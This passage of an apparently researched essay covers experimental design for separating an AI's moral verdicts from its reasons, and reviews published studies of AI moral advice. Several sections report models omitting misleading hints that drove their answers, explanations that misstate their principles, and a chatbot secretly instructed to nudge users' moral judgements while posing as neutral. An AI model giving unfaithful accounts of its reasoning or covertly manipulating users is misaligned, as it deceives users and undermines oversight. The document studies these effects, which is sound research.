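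Hase and colleagues did not think that leaking necessarily made an explanation bad. They estimated that people's own explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on the everyday questions and 97 per cent on the sentence task. When crowdworkers rated explanations, the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A researcher who asks pilot readers which version of her reasons-only text gives the best reasons, and uses that version, may therefore choose the one that leaks most.

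A later measure, introduced in *REV* (2022), is based on how much an explanation reduces a model's uncertainty about the answer. According to *RORA* (2024), both this measure and leakage-adjusted simulatability remain vulnerable to explanations that paraphrase the answer. *RORA*'s method finds the words likely to leak the answer, generates altered versions of the explanation, and trains an evaluator to ignore the leak.

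In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by telling the observer the model's answer at the start. The observer then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is 10 of the 30 available points, or a third.

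All these methods measure how well an observer can predict a model's answer, whereas the laptop study tests whether people come to agree with that answer. The researcher can still borrow the idea of testing each text for leaks and analysing the leaking texts separately. She has to adapt the test by showing her pilot readers the question, because her participants always see it.

She could have a language model do the guessing, but its guesses may not show whether a text gives away the verdict. Hase and colleagues used a small model as their observer, then did the guessing themselves for 600 items. They could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as not leaking. Newer models read much better, but they may guess correctly without using the text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict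 another model's classifications. On several datasets, the models scored above 70 per cent with only the task description and the category names, apparently because they were solving the task themselves. A model that guesses GPT-4o's verdict on the laptop might similarly rely on knowing what chatbots tend to recommend.

Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that deliberately leaks the answer, for comparison. The human pilot can do the same with a text that states the verdict outright. Readers who still get the verdict wrong probably aren't paying attention.

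### Comparing texts that leak with texts that don't

Suppose the main study has 20 dilemmas and the researcher has randomised which side the AI takes, so that agreement in the question-only condition averages 50 per cent. In the pilot, readers could guess the verdict from ten of the reasons-only texts but not from the other ten. These are invented results:

| Reasons-only texts | Question-only | Reasons-only | Full-advice | Added by the reasons | Added by the verdict |
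|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict easy to guess | 50% | 66% | 70% | 16 points | 4 points |
| Verdict hard to guess | 50% | 58% | 70% | 8 points | 12 points |

If the researcher pooled all the dilemmas, she would conclude that the reasons added 12 points and the verdict added 8. The separate results suggest that some people guessed the verdict from the leaking texts and deferred to it, which made the reasons look more persuasive than they were. Taking the midpoint of the separate results, as Hase and colleagues do, would give 12 and 8 again. The researcher should give more weight to the hard-to-guess texts, because they come closer to presenting reasons without a verdict.

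But the two sets of texts may differ in other ways. A strong argument can make the verdict easier to guess and also convince more people, so the reasons may account for all 16 points. To check, the researcher can write two versions of each text with the same considerations, add a revealing word such as "opportunity" to only one, and assign the versions at random. If the pilot shows that the word makes the verdict easier to guess, any extra agreement among that version's readers is better evidence of deference, though the word may also make the offer sound more attractive.

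She should classify the texts by the pilot readers' guesses rather than sort the main participants by whether they guessed the verdict themselves. People who favour the sale may assume the AI does too, so their agreement could cause their correct guesses.

### Taking out the reasons

For the verdict-only text, the researcher can delete everything that supports the recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) did this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the preprint of *Justification optional*, and left the wording of the advice unchanged. Deleting the reasons makes the text much shorter, so Landes and colleagues added filler.

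Filler may not be neutral. Repeating that a buyer has offered $300 may make people think about the money, and repeating that the seller accepted the uncle's offer may make them think about the promise. The researcher can test the filler by showing it, without the recommendation, to a small pilot group. If the group answers differently from people who read only the question, she needs to rewrite the filler.

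Filler can also make the AI look incompetent, since a person who asks for advice and gets the question back may reasonably wonder whether the AI can help. Landes and colleagues' participants rated the AI less trustworthy on average when it offered a recommendation and filler than when it offered good reasons. Another group could read the recommendation without filler, to test whether filler makes people less willing to follow it. The reasons-only text also needs a little filler, such as "Here are some points about the sale," to replace the opening recommendation.

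The recommendation should be identical in the verdict-only and full-advice conditions, including how confident it sounds. "You should definitely sell to the online buyer" may persuade more people than "you might consider selling to the online buyer", whatever follows it. Landes and colleagues' text with good reasons contained no explicit recommendation, whereas their text without reasons began with one. The explicit recommendation may have compensated for the missing reasons, which could help explain why the two texts did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

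The researcher also has to decide whether to tell participants that the advice came from an AI. If she doesn't, they may guess. In *A moral Turing test*, participants could tell whether a person or a language model had written a justification more often than chance, though less than 75 per cent of the time. A bare recommendation gives fewer clues about its source than a paragraph of reasons, so participants' guesses might differ between conditions. The simplest approach for a study of deference to AI is to name the AI in the same words in every condition that includes its advice. To find out whether people would defer as much to a human, she could attribute the same texts to a person for half of the participants, as Krügel and colleagues did when they presented ChatGPT's advice as coming from a "moral advisor".

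### Reasons from the reader, and empty reasons

Even a well-written verdict-only text can't stop people from thinking of their own reasons. After participants answer, the researcher can ask them to list what they thought about. If the verdict-only group mention the uncle's reaction much more often than the question-only group, some of the apparent deference may be reasoning that the verdict prompted. This is weak evidence, though, because people may invent reasons to justify an answer they copied.

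The researcher can also test whether people respond to the mere appearance of a reason. A *placebic* reason, named after the placebo pill, has the form of a reason but no useful content. In the laptop study, the AI's advice might read, "I recommend that you sell the laptop to the online buyer, because that is the better choice in this situation."

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used placebic reasons in an experiment with chess puzzles. When participants made a wrong move, an assistant recommended a better one. Some participants got only the recommendation. Others also got a placebic reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". When they later solved puzzles without help, those given informative reasons scored significantly higher than those given placebic ones.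 But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the assistant or how well they thought it explained its moves.

This is a reason not to rely on ratings to check whether participants have taken in the content of the advice. The experiment was small, with 25 people in each of those two groups after exclusions. The researchers had also expected placebic reasons to satisfy people more than no reasons, but they found no significant difference. One possibility they suggest is that the explanations interrupted and annoyed people.

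In the laptop study, a placebic group would help the researcher understand people like Joan, who trust the AI because it seems to argue well. If the empty reason produces more agreement than filler, people are responding to the look of an argument. If the full advice produces even more agreement, they are also responding to its content. The content might convince Ruth that the sale is right, or only convince Joan that the AI is competent, so the researcher still needs the reasons-only condition to tell these apart.

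### Whether the stated reasons are the AI's reasons

Many language models now write out their thinking before giving the user a shorter answer with a justification. The researcher could take the AI's reasons from either the thinking or the justification. Hase and colleagues use "reasoning" for explanations that a model produces without first fixing an answer, and "rationalizing" for those it produces to fit a given answer. They compared the two on leakage-adjusted simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. The rationalizing explanations scored higher in their tests, by 10.3 to 3.8 for one pair of methods on the everyday questions. However, the models were small ones from 2020, and a high score doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

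The thinking may seem more authentic, but it is often thousands of words long and hard to use, and it may include several tentative verdicts that the researcher would have to remove. Randomising the advised side creates another difficulty, because an AI that always recommends keeping the promise when left to itself has no thinking that led it to recommend the sale. The researcher has to ask it to write a case for the sale, which will justify a conclusion she chose. To treat both sides alike, she should ask for the case for keeping the promise in the same way. These justifications also look more like what chatbot users normally read.

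The reasons an AI gives may omit what actually influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as an answer attributed to a professor or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of these, the model's thinking mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, neither did in 11.8 per cent, and only the visible answer did in 0.5 per cent.

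The figures are approximate because Young searched for words such as "professor" and "leaked", which can miss paraphrases or pick up unrelated uses. The share of cases where only the thinking mentioned the hint also varied widely between models, from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent.

Written reasoning can also leave out the hint. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the correct answers to competition maths problems, labelled as restricted data, which raised its accuracy from 18 to 71 per cent. The model acknowledged the hint in only 3 per cent of its responses, although the researchers had asked it to show every step.

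Moral explanations can be misleading too. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle can't fully explain both choices.

But a model's explanations do help predict how it will answer related cases. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement in these predictions. About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observer models into making the wrong prediction.

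*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results in 13 models' responses to six moral dilemmas, one about a broken promise. The models' reasons were usually consistent with their choices, but some models gave abstract principles as reasons while choosing actions that better fitted ordinary rule-following. Language models classified the responses, so the findings depend partly on the accuracy of those classifications.

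The laptop study can still show whether reasons persuade people. Ruth can find a consideration convincing even if it had no influence on the AI, just as a juror can accept an argument that the lawyer doesn't believe. The researcher can report that people found the considerations the AI offered convincing, but not that they were convinced by whatever led the AI to its verdict, or that they checked its actual reasoning. For example, someone who accepted GPT-5.2's explanation for going straight would have adopted a principle that the model did not apply when the men and women changed places.

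### Faults to look for in the pilot

A small pilot will reveal only the larger faults. With 100 readers, the share who guess the verdict could be 10 points too high or too low by chance.

| Fault | How it shows up in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The reasons-only text still contains evaluative wording. | Readers guess the verdict more often than people who see only the question, and they mark particular words. |
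| The reasons all favour one side. | Readers guess the verdict and point to the balance of the considerations. |
| A two-sided list has lost the AI's weights. | Readers can't guess the verdict, and the list persuades fewer people than the AI's original answer even after the researcher adds the verdict. |
| The verdict-only text contains a reason. | Readers name a consideration when asked what support the AI gave. |
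| The filler favours one side. | People who read the filler without the verdict answer differently from people who read only the question. |
| The AI sounds more confident in one condition. | Readers of the verdict-only and full-advice texts give different ratings of how sure it was. |
| The source is unclear. | Readers in different conditions have different ideas about who wrote the advice. |
| Readers aren't paying attention. | Some get the verdict wrong even when the text states it outright. |

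## What experiments on AI moral advice have found

Several research groups have measured how much an AI's moral advice changes people's minds, and three of them also varied whether the AI gave reasons. In two of the three experiments, the reasons made no detectable difference. In the third, the researchers reported that people followed the AI's advice much more when it came with reasons. None of the three had a reasons-only group.

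### The footbridge, with and without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues showed 1,269 people an answer from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They then asked them whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, if that is the only way to stop it from killing five people. The researchers varied whether ChatGPT's answer was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", which made eight groups.

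Among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, these percentages approved of pushing:

| | ChatGPT favoured the sacrifice | ChatGPT opposed the sacrifice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice clearly affected people's judgements, and its effect was at least as large without an argument. Counting how many people agreed with the AI makes these figures comparable with those from the laptop study. When ChatGPT opposed the sacrifice and gave an argument, 27 per cent approved of pushing, so 73 per cent agreed with ChatGPT. Averaging the two sides gives 71.5 per cent agreement with the full advice (F) and 77 per cent with the verdict alone (V). The researchers randomised the side ChatGPT took, so Q is 50 per cent even without a question-only group. The verdict alone therefore raised agreement by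 27 points and the full advice by 21.5. The arguments seem to have reduced agreement by 5.5 points, though a difference of that size could easily be chance.

No one has measured R, the agreement that the arguments would have produced without the verdict. If the arguments alone would have persuaded no one, R is 50 per cent and verdict dependence (F − R) is 21.5 points. If they alone would have raised agreement to 70 per cent, verdict dependence is only 1.5 points. Both possibilities fit the published figures equally well.

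It is also unclear how much each side's advice changed people's judgements. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, put the same dilemma to 130 people in Japan, and 27 per cent thought pushing was appropriate before they had heard from an AI. If a similar share of Krügel and colleagues' participants held that view at the start, the advice against pushing changed almost nothing, and the advice in favour won over 40 to 50 people in every 100. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a short chatbot answer, but the two samples may have had quite different initial views.

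*Justification optional* reports the same pattern when the advice was attributed to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues had set out to explain why people follow a chatbot's moral advice. One possibility was that its arguments persuade them, since a chatbot has no moral authority but can produce plausible arguments. People followed the advice just as readily without arguments, however, whether it was attributed to a chatbot or a moral advisor. The researchers therefore suggest that advice from anyone offers an easy way to escape a dilemma. On this view, chatbots differ from other advisors only in making advice so easy to get.

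Another possible explanation is that people learned nothing new from ChatGPT's argument. Anyone who reads the footbridge dilemma can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a stranger in front of a trolley looks a lot like murder. People who read only the verdict could have thought of the argument themselves, in which case V − Q overstates how much they deferred.

### Good, missing and absurd reasons

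Landes and colleagues used less familiar, everyday dilemmas. In their first experiment, 189 people read GPT-4o's advice on six of them. Half believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from Frederick Shields, who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. People who read egoistic advice ended up 13 to 15 points closer to the egoistic end of the 100-point slider than people who read altruistic advice. The name on the advice made no significant difference to this effect, although participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT.

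The second experiment, with 490 participants, tested whether the AI's track record mattered. Before it advised on the laptop or the used car, a chatbot called AdviceAI answered questions that participants had made up. Half the participants got sensible answers. For the other half, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. For example, when one person asked how to handle a group project with idle teammates, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless chatbot's advice at −33 and the useful one's at 38.

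All participants then read the same advice about the original dilemma, and the useless chatbot was just as persuasive as the useful one. Landes and colleagues' estimates imply that the useless chatbot's altruistic advice moved answers by about 11 points and its egoistic advice by about 18, compared with 6 and 18 for the useful chatbot.

Someone who defers only to advisers with a good record wouldn't behave like this. But people may not have been weighing the reasons either, because the final piece of advice was itself evidence about the chatbot. After reading it, participants rated the useless chatbot's quality at about 1, up from −33. Joan, who trusts whatever sounds competent, could have come to trust the chatbot after reading four fluent sentences about a laptop, despite its earlier advice about potted plants.

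Landes and colleagues ran the third experiment to deal with this problem. All 663 participants used the useful chatbot and then read egoistic advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the egoistic option, while the absurd reasons backfired. The researchers report only a combined shift for the good-reasons and no-reasons groups, from 25.3 to 16.9, which implies that good reasons moved answers by about 10 points. The 3-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

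The researchers conclude that people defer to an AI whenever its advice seems good enough. On this account, people check the advice for red flags, such as sentient laptops, and follow it if they find none. This would explain the results of all three experiments, but the laptop texts differ in more than their reasons.

| Condition | How the laptop text expresses its verdict | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
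| Good reasons | It never recommends the sale outright, but it remarks that "it makes sense to maximize the value of your asset". | About 10 points towards the egoistic option |
| No reasons | "I recommend that you pursue the choice where you sell the laptop" | About 7 points towards the egoistic option |
| Absurd reasons | Selling for $300 is "definitely the best option". | About 7 points away from it |

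The good-reasons text has no explicit recommendation, so it is in some ways closer to a reasons-only text with severe verdict leakage than to full advice. Seen that way, the experiment found that an obviously slanted argument moved people about as far as an explicit recommendation did. Readers of the argument may have inferred AdviceAI's verdict and deferred to it, as Landes and colleagues' conclusion would require. Or the argument may have convinced its readers and the recommendation swayed the others, with effects that happened to be about the same size. The results don't show which explanation is right.

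The no-reasons text isn't quite free of reasons either. Its filler calls the online offer "a new opportunity", which makes the sale sound slightly more attractive and could have added to the 7 points.

The absurd reasons show that people read the advice and didn't follow it blindly. The absurd text also stated its verdict more forcefully than the others, so a confident recommendation was not enough to make people follow it. But a chatbot that cites fortune-telling squirrels no longer looks like an adviser at all, and an adviser's real mistakes are rarely so easy to spot. The experiment didn't test weak but sane reasons, such as that the online buyer had been very polite. If people rejected the sale after reading that, they would be judging reasons fairly closely, but if they followed it as readily as the good advice, they would be checking only very loosely for red flags.

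### An AI that gives its answer first

One experiment points in the other direction. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, follows the design of Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments. Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several others, all secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Many participants gave the group's wrong answer at least some of the time.

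The Russian researchers used 18 variations on the trolley problem instead of lines. In the human condition, each participant joined a video call with six other people, who gave identical scripted answers, and spoke third from last. In the two AI conditions, a robotic voice gave the scripted answers. Participants believed the voice belonged to an autonomous AI system working on the same task, but a member of the research team was playing recordings. One group heard only the AI's answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option "preserves more lives". Everyone answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

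For 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the researchers chose scripted answers that went against what most people consider acceptable. They report that the AI that gave reasons produced 0.8 standard deviations more conformity than the AI that gave none, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The AI that gave reasons produced about as much conformity as the six people did.

This would be an important result, but it is unclear what the researchers measured. In one passage they define conformity as the share of the 12 unconventional answers that a participant agreed with. The results they report, however, are average distances between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, apparently on a five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human group.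 The researchers count a smaller distance as more conformity, but they also say that the predicted answers came from the control group, who had heard no one else's answers.

Suppose the control group rates pushing someone off a bridge a 2, and the AI's scripted answer amounts to a 5. A participant who ignores the AI and answers 2 is at distance zero from the control group's rating, so the score counts her as conforming completely. A participant who follows the AI and answers 5 is at distance 3 and counts as independent. If the score works this way, the finding has to be reversed, and giving reasons made people *less* likely to follow the AI.

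Perhaps the researchers misdescribed the score and measured the distance from the scripted answers. Their interviews with some participants support this. People who heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss them. One said the model "has not been fully trained yet", and another called it a soulless machine. People who heard reasons were more respectful.

The human group's answers make the other reading hard to rule out. About 56 per cent of the answers its members gave aloud differed from those they wrote on their private forms, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group whose AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent in the group whose AI didn't. So they often agreed with the group in public and then wrote down something else. If the researchers calculated the score from the private forms, the human group's score should have been close to the control group's, and it was the closest of the three.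 The paper doesn't specify whether the score used the spoken or the written answers.

It would also help to know how far members of the control group were from their own average. People disagree about trolley problems, so even someone the AI had not influenced would be some distance from the predicted answer. The researchers compared only the three groups that had heard other answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI without reasons influenced anybody.

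It is also unclear which kind of moral reasoning the scripted answers used. The researchers describe them as deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules, such as the rule against killing, even when breaking a rule would save more people. But "preserves more lives" is the opposite kind of argument, and one participant complained that the AI "mathematically calculates" how many people to save. For all these reasons, the 0.8 is much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

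### Why reasons might matter only sometimes

If the researchers' own reading is right and reasons did make people follow the AI more, this result would conflict with the other two experiments. The most natural explanation would be that people ask for reasons only when a verdict seems wrong to them, so they would want reasons for "push him off the bridge" but not for "keep your promise".

The other experiments don't fit this very well, because one surprising verdict evidently isn't enough to make people insist on reasons. Pushing is the unpopular answer to the footbridge dilemma, but 77 per cent of Krügel and colleagues' participants approved of it after a bare recommendation, compared with 70 per cent after a recommendation with an argument. Participants in Landes and colleagues' third experiment started well on the altruistic side, at about 25 on a scale that ends at 50, and a bare egoistic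 recommendation still moved them.

The participants in Moscow heard up to 12 answers that conflicted with ordinary morality, and without any explanation they may have decided that the machine was broken. The second experiment by Landes and colleagues seems to count against this possibility, because a chatbot with a terrible record was as persuasive as one with a good record, but its final advice came with reasons. Nobody has tested a chatbot that has a terrible record and gives only a verdict, which may be what the Moscow participants heard. An experiment could easily do this by having the chatbot that recommended interpretive dance say only "I recommend that you sell the laptop to the online buyer."

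The AI also had a different role in the Moscow study, where participants heard the voice of an AI that was supposedly doing the same task as they were. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues presented the AI's answers as advice, and people may feel freer to ignore a fellow participant than an adviser. In Moscow, the group that heard reasons also listened to the AI for longer, because the other group heard no filler in their place, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the extra talking.

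A difference in subject matter seems a less promising explanation. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. The advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. But Krügel and colleagues found their large effects in the footbridge dilemma, which is among the most unpleasant.

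Whatever caused the difference, more agreement with the reasoned answers wouldn't show that people had accepted the reasons. In one interview, a participant who sounds like Ruth had thought an action "categorically wrong", but reconsidered when the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. In another, a participant who sounds more like Joan thought that the AI had the fundamentals of morality built in, and agreed that it probably knew more about moral questions than they did. Both responses would raise F − V.

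### Arguing against people's own answers

Tamura and colleagues ran a more confrontational experiment with 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over. Each participant judged the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which diverting the trolley to another track kills one person instead of five. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read the case aloud and answered again. On the switch dilemma, 32 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other, as did 37 per cent on the footbridge dilemma.

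This resembles a reasons-only test because nearly everything the participants read was argument. But each counterargument also asserted that the participant's answer was wrong. Deleting that sentence wouldn't have hidden the verdict, because a participant who had just said that pushing the man is inappropriate would have known it from reading ChatGPT's five points against that answer. The researchers explained only afterwards that they had prepared counterarguments to both answers and that the AI had not determined that anyone's judgment was incorrect, so until then a participant could reasonably have thought that it had.

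The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument. On the six-point scale, a move from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counts as a reversal, and some people would make that move without a counterargument, especially with an experimenter sitting there asking them to think again. A dissertation by Wolff provides some evidence that people aren't only being inconsistent. People in that research also decided twice, with advice from an AI or a human in between, and their decisions were substantially less stable when the advice opposed their first choice. Inconsistency alone wouldn't explain why the content of the advice mattered.

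Tamura and colleagues found that in both dilemmas, people who had found the question difficult were more likely to reverse their answer. In the switch dilemma, so were people who had been less confident in their first answer. Trust in AI made no significant difference. This fits Krügel and colleagues' idea that people use advice as an escape, since those who struggle with a decision have the most reason to want one. In Ikeda's studies, too, people with a stronger fear of being wrong were more open to advice from both ChatGPT and experts. But Tamura's result fits Ruth just as well, because a person who can barely decide between two options doesn't need much of an argument to switch.

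Among the older participants, the 30 who reversed their answer to the footbridge dilemma did worse than the 44 who didn't on nine of ten cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that those who reversed may have relied on ChatGPT to save mental effort. These participants may instead have understood the five arguments but had more trouble thinking of replies. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish whether people were sensibly updating their beliefs, saving effort, conforming or giving in to undue persuasion.

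### Persuasion without a stated verdict

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to including a reasons-only condition. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. Half of the conversations were about the act, and the other half were about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

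The chatbot that discussed the act had secret instructions to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. It posed as neutral and used questions and comparisons instead of stating a view. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. After the harmless conversations, the average barely changed.

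The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so these figures may partly reflect the tendency of people who give an extreme rating to give a less extreme one the next time, with or without a chatbot. The harmless conversations don't rule this out by themselves, because they followed a mixture of high and low ratings, and drifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

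If they are right, considerations can change people's moral judgments even when the AI never states its verdict. In the laptop study's terms, R − Q would be greater than zero. The changes also lasted two weeks, which is weak evidence that people thought about the issue, at least on Petty and Cacioppo's account of which attitude changes last.

This still isn't a true reasons-only condition. Nobody asked participants which side they thought the chatbot favored, and after five minutes of pointed questions many may have been able to tell. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants found this chatbot no more likeable or convincing than the one that talked about pets. But a person can notice that a chatbot is taking sides and like it just as much. Every conversation was also different, so researchers had no fixed text to check for hints of a verdict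 or compare with a version that stated one.

An experiment from November 2026 separates verdicts from reasons in another way. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, you have to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who values caring for friends above achievement, the three chatbots would respond like this:

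- The first recommends the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- The second also recommends the party, because turning up will be good for your reputation.
- The third recommends staying at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself.

Participants picked the chatbot they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the third kind 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. People therefore don't seem to simply want an AI that tells them to do what they already want. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant would favour and never asked about the dilemma itself, so some people who preferred the third chatbot may already have wanted to stay at home.

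Every one of these replies contained a verdict, and the experiment measured which adviser people liked, so it can't show whether the reasons changed anyone's mind. For each dilemma, the researchers paired each possible verdict with each of the competing values, then had people who didn't know the intended answers identify the verdict and the value in each reply. Another study could use replies written this way to keep the verdict fixed and vary the reasons, to see whether they affect people's judgments.

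### Why researchers can't just ask

Asking people whether the AI influenced them would be much simpler than adding extra conditions. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did this, run three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, judged either the switch or the footbridge dilemma, and then said whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Eighty per cent said they would.

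That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong to say the advice made no difference to them, because an AI can have a large effect on a group without changing most of its members' views. If advice raises agreement from 50 to 72 per cent, it may have changed the minds of only 22 people in 100, and the other 78 may be right that it didn't affect them.

More tellingly, participants could not accurately discount the advice's influence when judging what they would have said without it. They were randomly assigned the advice they read, so accurate answers should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, people who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to believe that they would have favoured it anyway, in both dilemmas and whether the advice came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. Participants were a little more realistic about others. Only 67 per cent thought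 that other people would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 participants, those who could correctly identify both their adviser and what it had recommended. Some of them may have known that the advice had swayed them but been unwilling to admit it. Researchers can't use their answers about the advice's influence, whether they hid it or didn't notice it.

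Landes and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment. Good reasons and bare recommendations moved people towards the egoistic option, and absurd reasons moved them away from it. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. Teng and colleagues' participants changed their ratings after talking to one chatbot but not the other, yet found the two equally convincing.

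All of these questions were about whether the AI had influenced people. To distinguish Ruth from Colin, people would have to know why it influenced them, which is even harder. Colin may sincerely remember being struck by the point about the uncle, because he read it just before he changed his mind.

### What each experiment left out

| Experiment | Question-only | Reasons-only | Verdict-only | Full-advice |
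|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, first experiment | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Justification optional* | No, but average agreement would be 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, third experiment | Only each person's answer before the advice | No | Yes, with filler | Partly: the laptop text only implies its verdict |
| *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* | Yes, but not as a comparison group for the conformity score | No | Yes | Yes |
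| Tamura and colleagues | Only each person's answer before the counterargument | No | No | Yes |
| Teng and colleagues | Each person's first rating, and ratings around a harmless chat | Nearly: the chatbot hid its aim, but nobody measured leakage | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, but the outcome is a choice of adviser |

No published experiment on AI moral advice seems to have included a proper reasons-only condition, so nobody has measured verdict dependence. Teng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring R − Q, but its results can't be combined with those of the other experiments because it used different questions, a different scale and a conversation instead of a text.

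A reasons-only group wouldn't have been hard to add. It could have read the sentences that Krügel and colleagues deleted from ChatGPT's advice, with anything that revealed the verdict edited out.

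## What experiments on questions with correct answers add

Researchers have already run reasons-only groups outside ethics, on questions such as which of two meals contains more fat. Because these questions have correct answers, the experiments, unlike the laptop study, can also measure whether reasons help people tell an AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones or only make people agree with it more.

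Suppose an AI answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 75 right. These invented figures show what might happen when a researcher adds reasons to its verdicts:

| What people see | Follow right verdicts | Follow wrong verdicts | Agree with the AI overall | Answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 70% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Verdict with helpful reasons | 80% | 40% | 70% | 75% |
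| Verdict with merely persuasive reasons | 80% | 60% | 75% | 70% |

Both helpful and merely persuasive reasons make people agree with the AI more and answer more questions correctly. But merely persuasive reasons improve accuracy only because this AI is usually right, and a change unrelated to the argument, such as a nicer font, might do the same. To tell the two kinds of reasons apart, a researcher has to look at right and wrong verdicts separately. Helpful reasons widen the gap between how often people follow right verdicts and how often they follow wrong ones from 20 points to 40, while merely persuasive reasons leave it at 20.

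The laptop study can provide data only for the overall agreement column, and a researcher relying on that column would think the merely persuasive reasons were better.

### Learning from an explanation alone

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina showed people two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each answer depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question tested what people already knew. On the second, they might get help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. The third, again without help, tested whether they had learned the fact.

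The researchers ran three experiments, which differed in what the Meal Assistant showed. In each, participants also answered some questions without the AI and were told only whether their answers were right. The scores below give improvement as a share of the maximum possible, so someone who goes from 50 to 75 per cent correct scores 0.5.

| What the AI showed | Participants | Improvement while helped (without AI) | Learning afterwards (without AI) |
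|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Recommendation and explanation, after people had given their own answer | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but people learned measurably only from the explanation by itself. The effect on learning was 0.23, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, and results were similar in a replication with 300 people. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people given only an explanation learn because they must work out which meal it favours, instead of acting on a recommendation.

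If moral advice works the same way, adding a verdict could make people stop thinking about the reasons. The reasons-only group might then agree with the AI because the reasons convinced them, while the full-advice group agreed equally often because they took the AI's word. Verdict dependence (F − R) would be zero even though many people in the full-advice group had deferred. The transfer case with the bicycle could reveal this, since it tests how well people can apply a reason without the AI's help.

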